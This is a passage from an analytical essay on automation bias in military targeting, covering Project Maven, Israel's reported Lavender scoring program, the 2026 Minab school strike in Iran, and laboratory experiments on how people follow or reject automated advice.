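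A sharper camera might have shown the children in Kabul, but it could not have shown what was inside a closed jug. Baldor's *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* quotes Said telling reporters that activity which seemed nefarious "could also be very benign". To tell the two apart, the team needed information from another source, such as the name of the organisation whose office Ahmadi kept visiting.

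### When software finds the vehicle

Project Maven began as an effort to have software detect objects such as vehicles in drone video. Its role in one disputed strike became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, combines Manson's account with a survivor's.

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer called Barakat home from an olive press. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected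 his claim that it had harmed civilians, and the results of a second review remain unpublished.

If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Somebody still had to decide that the vehicle was a threat, and the public account doesn't explain how. If the commander treated the detection itself as a sign of hostility, he relied too much on Maven, which would presumably have picked out any passing van. He may instead have relied on the van's direction or its distance from the raid, which would be the same kind of inference that failed in Uruzgan.

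Even so, the detection probably changed what happened, since the commander was unlikely to attack a vehicle nobody had noticed. Software that finds more vehicles gives people more decisions to make, and they have no pattern of life for a vehicle that appears in the middle of a raid. But a missed truck full of fighters could have killed the soldiers at the compound. Similar software could also, in principle, have drawn attention to the children in the Kabul courtyard.

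Few public figures exist on Maven's accuracy. Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. The software has had more than two years to improve since then, so it may be more accurate now.

Software that misses more tanks than people do can still help if it finds some of the tanks they miss. If people miss 16% of tanks, the software misses 40% and their misses are independent, both will miss 6.4%. The benefit shrinks if the same trees or snow hide a tank from both. These figures leave out false alarms, such as tractors marked as tanks, so they don't show how far an analyst can trust a label.

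Performance can also vary from place to place. Shabibi reports that Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, and software that works well over Somali scrubland may do worse over a Syrian hill village. Testers can measure this for tanks and vans by checking the labels against the images, but this method does not work for a judgement that a van is hostile. The image of Barakat's van, for example, did not show where its passengers were going.

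## How people use automated advice: the experiments

In an experiment on overreliance, researchers can choose in advance when an automated aid will be wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported one of the first such experiments in 1999. Students watched the instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event, students with the aid missed it more often than students with only the instruments. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, many followed it, although they had learned that the instruments were always right.

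Parasuraman and Manzey explained such errors in a 2010 review as a problem of attention. Checking an aid takes attention away from other work, and an analyst who checks a good aid rarely finds a mistake. Suppose each check takes two minutes. If the aid is wrong in 30 cases out of 100, she finds a mistake for about every seven minutes of checking. If it is wrong in one case out of 100, finding a mistake takes more than three hours of checking on average. She therefore has the most reason to stop checking the best aids. Some people look at contrary evidence but take in too little of it to change their minds.

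### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

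In most rounds, participants then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. They chose at random whether the advice would be right or wrong, regardless of the description.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The researchers had predicted that people with a little knowledge of AI would rely on it more than people with none, and the results broadly fit. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI (a mixture of knowledge, experience and familiarity), 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The last figure is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered the survey's two quiz questions about AI correctly.

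How often people switched their answers also depended on their skill at the task. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The description of the adviser mattered less, and saying it had been extensively tested raised switching by under two percentage points.

These figures measure how often people changed their minds, which is different from overreliance. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an algorithm she believes is well tested, and would be unwise to ignore it. Horowitz and Kahn also acknowledge that they tested only one military task, and on the public rather than on people who do such work.

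### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Young, university-educated public | West Point cadets |
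|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Switched after advice from an extensively tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
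| Switched after advice from an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the real difference may be larger. The task had two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. The cadets were more skilful, so they had more chances to be misled. If both groups were as accurate as they had been during practice, wrong advice led the public to change about 35% of their correct first answers and the cadets about 11%.

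Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons about AI explain the result, but say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft and so needed advice less. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment can't have removed all of the effect of skill. The comparison also can't separate the effect of West Point's teaching from the effect of its admissions.

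Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets had been told. But the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so it did not help them spot bad advice. An inflated accuracy figure from a vendor would presumably influence them too.

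The experiment covered commission errors but not omission errors, because participants could not revise an answer unless they had received advice.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Participants deferred far more to automated advice in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told them that it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

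In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy was 72% before the advice and fell to 54% in the rounds where the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, with 423 people, participants reversed their identification 67% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65% before the advice to 41% in those rounds.

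If an adviser is only as accurate as the person it advises, their answers are equally likely to be right when they disagree, so switching most of the time makes sense only if the adviser is more accurate. In the second experiment, participants rated the robots as more capable than themselves, although they never learned whether any answer was right. They were also more likely to switch when they felt unsure, which would have been a good strategy with a competent adviser.

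The robot's agreement also misled people. It raised their confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the robot gave its opinions at random and its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An analyst can make the same mistake when a second program confirms her first impression, and nobody will notice the mistake if the impression happens to be right.

The task probably explains part of the difference from the cadets' results. In the easier aircraft rounds, the evidence was on the screen, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a picture that was no longer shown. Some analysts are in a similar position because they receive a label or score but lack the clearance or time to open the record behind it.

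Holbrook and colleagues emphasize that their task does not resemble real military identification. They did not test soldiers or police officers, and the simulation was not especially stressful.

### Reading reports and hunting for mines

In *The Role of Trust and Automation*, Hoye, Caylor and colleagues (2018) used tasks closer to real intelligence work, much of which is reading. They randomly assigned 458 people to one of three ways of annotating text, then gave them three simulated intelligence tasks with guidance from an automated aid. People who trusted the aid more did better on all three tasks, and this relationship did not differ significantly between the types of annotation.

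Any aid that is mostly right would produce a link between trust and performance, so the link alone is not a good reason to encourage trust. If an aid is right 90% of the time, someone who follows it blindly scores 90% and accepts every one of its mistakes. It is also unclear whether trust improves performance, because people may come to trust the aid when they are already doing well.

An aid can also do harm without giving wrong advice. *Human Interaction with the Output of Information Extraction Systems* (Zaroukian, Caylor and colleagues, 2019) found that people understood a text better without markup from information extraction software.

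Other defence researchers have studied what happens when users know how reliable an aid is. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people from a Canadian university to look for mines in sonar pictures, half of which contained one. In some sessions, software drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It classified about 83% of the pictures correctly throughout, but the researchers varied which kind of mistake it made more often. At one setting it marked 12% of the empty pictures and missed 22% of the mines, and at the other it marked 24% and missed 10%. The researchers told only one of the two groups of participants which setting was in use.

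The uninformed group became more willing to report a mine when the software produced more false alarms. The informed group kept a steadier standard for reporting mines and trusted the software more, but was no better at telling mines from other objects.

The software didn't help either group much. After practice, people were right 84% of the time working alone and 81% or 82% of the time with the software. The usual mathematical model of detection suggests that someone who gave each box its proper weight could have been right about 90% of the time, if their mistakes and the software's had been independent. The participants therefore underused good advice, followed bad advice, or did both.

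The instructions also gave the informed group the wrong false alarm rate for the higher setting. The stated rate was 24% of trials, but the software marked 24% of the *empty* pictures, which was 12% of all trials. Precision also depends on the base rate, as with SKYNET's flags. Mines appeared in half the pictures, and 79% of the boxes at this setting were right. If only one picture in 1,000 had contained a mine, about one box in 270 would have been right.

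How an aid presents its reliability may matter as much as the figure itself. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three Canadian experiments on systems that help soldiers avoid shooting their own side. Users' trust in a system did not always match its reliability, but it still guided how they used the system. In the third experiment, people's judgements became more accurate when a graphic showed reliability by visibly degrading. They also relied on the system more appropriately when this information was part of the main display rather than separate. Knocton's participants, by contrast, heard a percentage before they started and had to remember it.

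### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore aids that would help them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it afterwards, even when it was more accurate than a human forecaster. Horowitz and Kahn found that when people had little general trust in AI, their willingness to switch their answers depended little on how well tested the algorithm was. Such distrust is as badly calibrated as blind faith, because evidence about the particular tool has little effect on it.

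The cadet study's figure for how often participants rejected correct advice, about 45% of rounds in both groups, is probably too high because it counts anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice. If 702 people each did five easy rounds and got AI advice in 45% of them, that would make about 1,580 rounds, close to the 1,592 the study reports. The total therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer after the AI agreed would then count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that they cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

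Their real-life example of distrust is also disputed. They write that the Aegis system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification, which is the reverse of Crootof's account. Which bias the incident shows depends on what the crew's screens displayed, and that has not been settled.

False alarms are a common cause of distrust. Knocton and colleagues describe earlier research on the "cry-wolf" effect, in which users start to ignore a system that has often been wrong, even when its alerts are correct. They add that false alarms do more damage than misses because users notice them more. People also comply less as an aid's precision falls, which is often reasonable. If one in 90 flagged phones belongs to a courier, an analyst who rejects every flag is right 89 times out of 90.

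But in real work an analyst can usually look for more evidence, which most of these experiments did not allow. Suppose a program warns that a child has entered a courtyard, and its warnings are right one time in five. An analyst who dismisses every warning will be right 80% of the time. She should still replay the video after each warning, because a replay takes seconds and there may be a child in the courtyard. An experiment that let her only accept or reject the warnings would score four out of five dismissals as correct, and would not measure whether she looked again.

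### What makes people rely on an aid more or less

Automation bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

Accountability has some of the clearest evidence behind it. In a second experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Those participants made fewer errors of both kinds. This suggests that what a commander holds analysts responsible for matters. If she judges them by how many target folders they finish, they have little reason to spend an hour on a check that might remove one.

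*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from company reports. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI left more mistakes uncorrected. An analyst who can accept a label with one click but must write a paragraph to dispute it faces a similar choice.

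The evidence on workload is less clear. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) reports an experiment in which 126 people had to choose a safe route for a military convoy. An automated tool and a human adviser disagreed about the route, so participants always had an alternative to the tool. Their trust in the tool fell as their workload rose. If attention is the problem, busier people should check less and rely more on the tool. That could still be true, because a busy person may trust a tool less and still use it for lack of time to do anything else.

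The effect of time pressure alone is harder to assess from the aircraft studies. People switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds could differ in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible.

Fatigue seems to impair people's judgement of their own answers. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* reports that, in an undersea threat detection task, automatic cues to possible targets did not improve performance when people were alert. Detection with the cues held steady as people tired. However, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, so their stated confidence would have been a less reliable guide for a supervisor at the end of a shift than at the start.

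### How far the results apply to analysts

The most encouraging evidence comes from experiments in which experts did familiar work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments on systems that explain their advice. In five of the experiments that found automation bias, the participants were paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Three experiments that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker bias, and all four that found no bias also tested experts on familiar tasks.

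Parasuraman and Manzey reached a more pessimistic conclusion from older research, much of it on aviation. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and reported that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. The two reviews cover different systems, and the newer one includes only a handful of studies of experts. Together, they suggest that expertise reduces automation bias in some jobs but does not remove it.

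Whether experience helps an analyst catch a program's mistakes probably depends on how often she learns the right answer. Someone who has seen thousands of confirmed tanks knows what a wrong tank label looks like, but few analysts ever find out for certain whether the man they called a courier was one. Twenty years of such judgements may make an analyst faster and more confident without making her any better at spotting the program's errors.

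The laboratory aids were also wrong unusually often. The aircraft advisers and Holbrook's robot were no more accurate than a coin toss, and the mine detector failed on one picture in six. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reports that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a targeting program fails once in 200 cases, the analyst may not be watching for the error. Experiments with error-prone aids could therefore underestimate how often experienced users miss the rare mistakes of an accurate one.

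Hardly any of these studies involved people working together for days, and experiments on people working alone can't measure how colleagues affect an analyst's trust in a tool. In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2008), each of the 60 "teams" consisted of one person and two software agents. *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022) found that trust in AI often depended on the people who built it or used its results. A respected colleague who doubts a tool could keep an inexperienced analyst from following a bad recommendation, but one who is enthusiastic about it could lead the whole office to rely on it too much.

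*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) was the longest study, at three months. In it, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant that helped with tasks such as target validation. The cadets then had to choose between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answer. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer did so again.

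The robot's advice evidently still influenced cadets who had worked with it for months. But the study can't show overreliance, because the dilemma had no correct answer. It also had no comparison group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers simply because they were asked again.

Studies of working professionals tend to be small. The US Army's aeromedical research laboratory (USAARL), for example, tested 17 active-duty aviators with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. *Trusted Partners*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that most research on trust concerns older kinds of automation. It also says that defence researchers have focused on building trustworthy features into systems and paid less attention to how people and machines work together.

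The direction of the main results is thus a better guide for a targeting office than their size. The office can reasonably expect its analysts to rely more on a tool when they cannot check its evidence, and less when they are skilled and answerable for mistakes. West Point cadets followed 8% of the wrong advice they were given, but that is not a good reason to expect the same rate from analysts.

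The largest gap concerns omission errors. None of the experiments with cadets or members of the public tested whether people would think to look for evidence that their tools had left out. In the aircraft and mine experiments, everything a participant could use was in the picture in front of her. The analysts in the Takhar case needed to look up a man whose name was listed in their own files as an alias, and nothing on their screens prompted them to.

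## Approving targets at speed: Gaza and Minab

The Israeli and American militaries say that people decide what to attack, whatever software they use. How much protection this human review gives depends on how long a reviewer has for each target and what evidence she can examine. The table shows the total review hours for 1,000 targets.

| Time per target | Reviewer hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed to finish in 12 hours |
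|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 28 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 167 |

A reviewer can read a label or listen to a voice in 20 seconds. In 20 minutes she can check the dates of the records and study a recent picture. Two hours might be enough to compare pictures from different years, read the original reports and search for the place by name.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, and reviewers would catch five of them by spending 20 seconds on each proposal or 80 by spending two hours on each. The longer checks take 1,994 more hours in total and find 75 more mistakes, or about 27 hours for each. An officer with a deadline may think that takes too long, but any of those 75 mistaken targets could be a family's home.

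Faster software leaves less time to review each target unless the military also adds reviewers. Twenty-eight people working 12 hours each can give 20 minutes to each of 1,000 targets. If the software proposes 3,000, they have less than seven minutes for each.

More time helps only if reviewers can find the evidence of a mistake. In the Takhar case, that evidence was outside the target folder, so a whole day spent reading the folder might not have revealed the mistake.

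### How Lavender scored people

The best-known account of 20-second approvals comes from the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a program called Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. He had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously.

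They said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a fighter in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Like SKYNET, it learned from the records of known members and looked for people who resembled them. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, gives examples of features such a program could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Many civilians also change phones and move often during a war, because bombing drives families from their homes and they use whatever phones still work.

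One source who had worked with the military's data scientists said the training examples included civil defence workers. A program trained on rescue workers as examples of fighters will tend to give other rescue workers high scores.

The military also had to decide how high a score made a person a suspected fighter. The officers said it kept changing this threshold, and that at one point Lavender had marked 37,000 people, a figure that does not show how many were attacked.

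### What the 90% measured

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They found that it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time, and the military then approved its general use. Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had chosen someone.

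The staff sampled people whom Lavender had already marked, so the 90% figure estimates its precision, which nobody could calculate for SKYNET. If the estimate is right, the list of 37,000 contained about 3,700 mistakes. Those mistakes amount to about 0.16% of Gaza's other residents, nearly the same false alarm rate as SKYNET's first forest. Lavender's precision could be so much higher because members of armed groups are far more common in Gaza than al-Qaeda couriers are in Pakistan.

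Sampling error matters little here. With a sample of 300 people, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, which puts the number of mistakes between roughly 2,400 and 5,000.

A bigger uncertainty is what the checkers counted as correct. "Affiliation with Hamas" could include a civil defence worker or a clerk, whom the law of war generally protects. If one in ten of the "correct" results was someone like that, only 81% of the marked people were fighters. The checkers may also have consulted the same phone data as Lavender, and could then have repeated its mistakes.

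The 90% figure would also go out of date whenever the military lowered the threshold. For example, if a list of 20,000 people were 95% right and a lower threshold extended it to 37,000 people and 90%, the number of mistakes would rise from 1,000 to 3,700. Of the 17,000 added people, 2,700, or 16%, would be mistakes. An officer who relied on the overall figure when reviewing one of the added names would underestimate the chance of a mistake.

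### A check that catches one kind of mistake

The officers said the remaining human check was often only to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. One officer listened for a male voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

This check can catch only mistakes that put a woman on the list. If women made up a tenth of the 3,700 mistakes, removing all of them would raise the list's precision from 90% to about 91%. A man who shared a fighter's name or had bought a fighter's old phone would still pass, and Abraham's sources named both as causes of error.

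At 20 seconds each, 60 targets a day take 20 minutes. An eight-hour shift would allow eight minutes for each, so a shortage of time does not fully explain the speed. The officer may have had other work, but his superiors had also stopped asking for more than the voice check once they believed the 90% figure.

If the wrong man was carrying a target's phone, a strike could kill his family as well as him. The sources said a second program, "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a marked man had entered his home, and that the military accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill a junior fighter.

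### The denial and later evidence

The Israeli military said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

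The denial's point about independent examination is compatible with the sources' account, because a directive can require one while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds checking a voice. The claim about prediction is harder to accept. A week after Abraham's article, The Guardian reported on a February 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's artificial intelligence centre explained how his staff started with some known members of a group and used "data science magic powder" to find the rest. He said they had done this in Gaza in 2021, and that people made the final decisions.

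The lecture shows that Unit 8200 had built a program of the kind the military later denied using. The lecture was given before the war, so it can't confirm the figures of 37,000, 90% or 20 seconds, which still depend on the anonymous officers' accounts.

In August 2025, +972 Magazine, its Hebrew-language partner Local Call and The Guardian reported on an Israeli intelligence database with about 47,000 names of Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. In May 2025, the database listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, and Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The military called the published figures incorrect. Even if correct, the figures don't measure Lavender's errors, because most of the other dead may have been bystanders whom no program had marked.

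### A school in the target database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Unnamed officials told The New York Times that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. American forces were attacking an adjacent Revolutionary Guards navy base that had once included the school building. A building should be easier to identify than a person because it stays in one place.

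Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 by name, 123 of them children. In April an Iranian prosecutor announced a final total of 156, down from 168. The highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, comes from Iranian state media and appears in Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The figure of 168 children is probably the earlier total for all the dead, misreported as children alone.

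Satellite images showed the building's change of use. The table combines satellite evidence from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report, with Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's findings and the summary of CNN's findings in Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026).

| Date | What happened at the site |
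|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the naval base share one compound |
| 2015 to early 2016 | A wall separates them and the building gets its own entrances |
| 2017 | A play area appears on Google Earth |
| 2018 | Painted walls and a football pitch are visible |
| 2019 | An American analyst notices the changes |
| 2022 | More walls separate a clinic from the surrounding buildings |
| December 2025 | A satellite picture shows dozens of children in the schoolyard |

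The analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The military is years late in replacing it with a system called MARS.

Every site in the database has an agency responsible for keeping its record current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that for Minab this was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff. If someone who knew the process wasn't sure which, each office could have left the work to the other.

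Staff reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting the database. US Senator Kaine (2026) complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Repeated validation makes a record look reliable, but it improves reliability only when the checks are independent. If five independent reviewers each had a 70% chance of noticing the school, the chance that all five would miss it would be about 0.2%. If the last four only confirmed that the entry matched the previous one, the chance would be 30%, the same as for a single review.

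Old pictures don't fully explain the mistake. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The football pitch and painted walls were already visible by then. So either nobody looked closely at the picture, or someone did and trusted the label.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

Three sources told CNN in July that automatic alerts in the target database marked the intelligence on some Iranian targets as years out of date and in need of checking, Harici reports. Adding a target to the strike list required a senior officer's approval, and senior commanders approved these targets despite the alerts. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

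Analysts had been trying to update thousands of records before the war. They began with mobile targets and anything that immediately threatened American forces, and left fixed sites for later. That order made sense for protecting troops, but an old record of a fixed site can omit a new school, and the record for the base at Minab was more than ten years old.

The American air campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to Erfan's summary. The number of reviewers at Central Command isn't public, but The New York Times reports that two intelligence agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the military's regional commands. A hundred analysts working 12 hours a day could spend 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets in under a third of a day, or two hours on each in less than two days. Spending two hours on each of 5,000 targets would take them more than eight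 days. The command probably had time for a basic check of the first day's targets, but not for a thorough check of every record it was trying to update.

These hours also matter legally. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) explains that the law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. It is hard to argue that checking this building was not feasible. According to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an internet search could have prevented the disaster, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

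American doctrine also includes vetting, an optional check of whether the intelligence is accurate. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether the command asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Only one member of Central Command's ten-person civilian harm team was left.

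If CNN's sources are right, the software had warned the commanders, so they were not relying on it too much. They may have believed the warning and accepted the risk to save time. A warning attached to many records is also easy to dismiss, because it doesn't show which site is now a school.

### What staff expected of Maven

Palantir's Maven Smart System helped turn the military's information into a strike list. According to the Washington Post report, it suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Bloomberg found that Maven helped staff do work on target lists in minutes that used to take hours. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

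Accepting Maven's suggestion to attack the site would be a commission error, and anyone who left the record's date unchecked because no alert had appeared made an omission error. The same officer could make both within a minute.

The absence of an alert is evidence only if the software checks for the problem. Suppose one old record in five is wrong. If Maven flagged 80% of the wrong records and none of the correct ones, an unflagged record would be wrong only about 5% of the time. If Maven did not check for old records at all, an unflagged record would still be wrong 20% of the time. An officer who mistakenly assumed that Maven made this check would underestimate the chance of error by a factor of about four.

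Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first statement may fairly describe the company's obligations, but it also suggests that staff were relying on Maven for a check it was not supposed to perform. Palantir added such a check after the strike.

The staff had some reason for their expectation. Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings about old data, and a user could easily assume that software combining many sources would pass those warnings on. It is not publicly known whether Maven displayed them. If it did not, CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are consistent, because people who opened the database would have seen a warning that people working only in Maven would have missed.

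### People, software or both

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people, saying analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite pictures and had either missed public information about the school or left it out of the database. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They could have asked for software to compare satellite pictures from different dates, but only if they had already noticed something odd. It is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

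The military has made this mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, according to The New York Times. The strike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site, relying on a check they had not seen, much as staff in 2026 reportedly relied on Maven.

*27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* argues that the school probably entered the target list years ago, as part of an old plan for war with Iran, and that Maven and Claude may have added to the rush without causing this error. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. But planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and another source did not know whether the school was among them.

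Bloomberg's September account lists overreliance on AI alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes further, because overreliance is a mistake by the people using a tool. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

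The accounts from March and September may both be right. People wrongly left the building in the database as a military site, Maven may have retrieved it from there and ranked it, and staff may have assumed from the ranking that somebody had checked it. In that case Maven's recommendation was based on the old record and added no evidence to it. The New York Times reported that Central Command officers created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data, whereas the Washington Post says Maven issued coordinates. The officers could have used Maven to create them, but no public account establishes this.

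Albergotti's sources make a good case that software could catch such errors, but a weaker case that the software in use was making strikes more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or improved targeting. A rise in deaths after the military introduced Maven does not show that Maven caused the rise, because the number and type of strikes also changed between campaigns.

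The role of Claude, the language model used within Maven, is even less certain. Albergotti describes it as quickly scanning and summarising documents for Maven. The Decoder credits Claude with about 1,000 suggested targets, but it may be treating the whole system's output as Claude's, since The Washington Post attributes the suggestions to Maven. Other accounts say that Claude only identified points of interest, though this could differ little from suggesting targets if busy officers sent most of those points straight to the target list. None of these accounts connects Claude to the school in particular.

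### What the government has confirmed

Very little of this account has been officially confirmed. By June the United States had not formally admitted harming civilians at Minab, Airwars notes, though it had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Hegseth has said that the military is investigating and never targets civilians. President Trump first blamed Iran but later acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, Cohen reports. The claims about the analyst's note, the bypassed warnings and the staff's expectations of Maven come from anonymous sources or from news summaries of what they said. Kaine repeats some of these claims on the record in his letter, but he cites only public reporting for them.

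CNN's and Bloomberg's sources may overlap, so their agreement that the data was old is not necessarily corroboration. The satellite pictures are independent of both reports and clearly show that the database was wrong, but they can't show who saw a warning or what anyone expected of Maven.

Members of Congress said an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had not published it by 23 October, and there was no sign of its release by early December.

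On that October day David Petraeus, who had defended the Takhar strike as commander in Afghanistan, said that AI had helped with the targeting at Minab, but he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since American procedure requires a human to make it. The unpublished report could establish whether the record's age was on that person's screen and how long they had to review the record.

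## Finding out after a strike whether the target was right

Satellite pictures made the mistake at Minab easy to confirm, but a military that never learns who died in a strike can't tell whether the target was right. It also can't work out how often its identifications are wrong.

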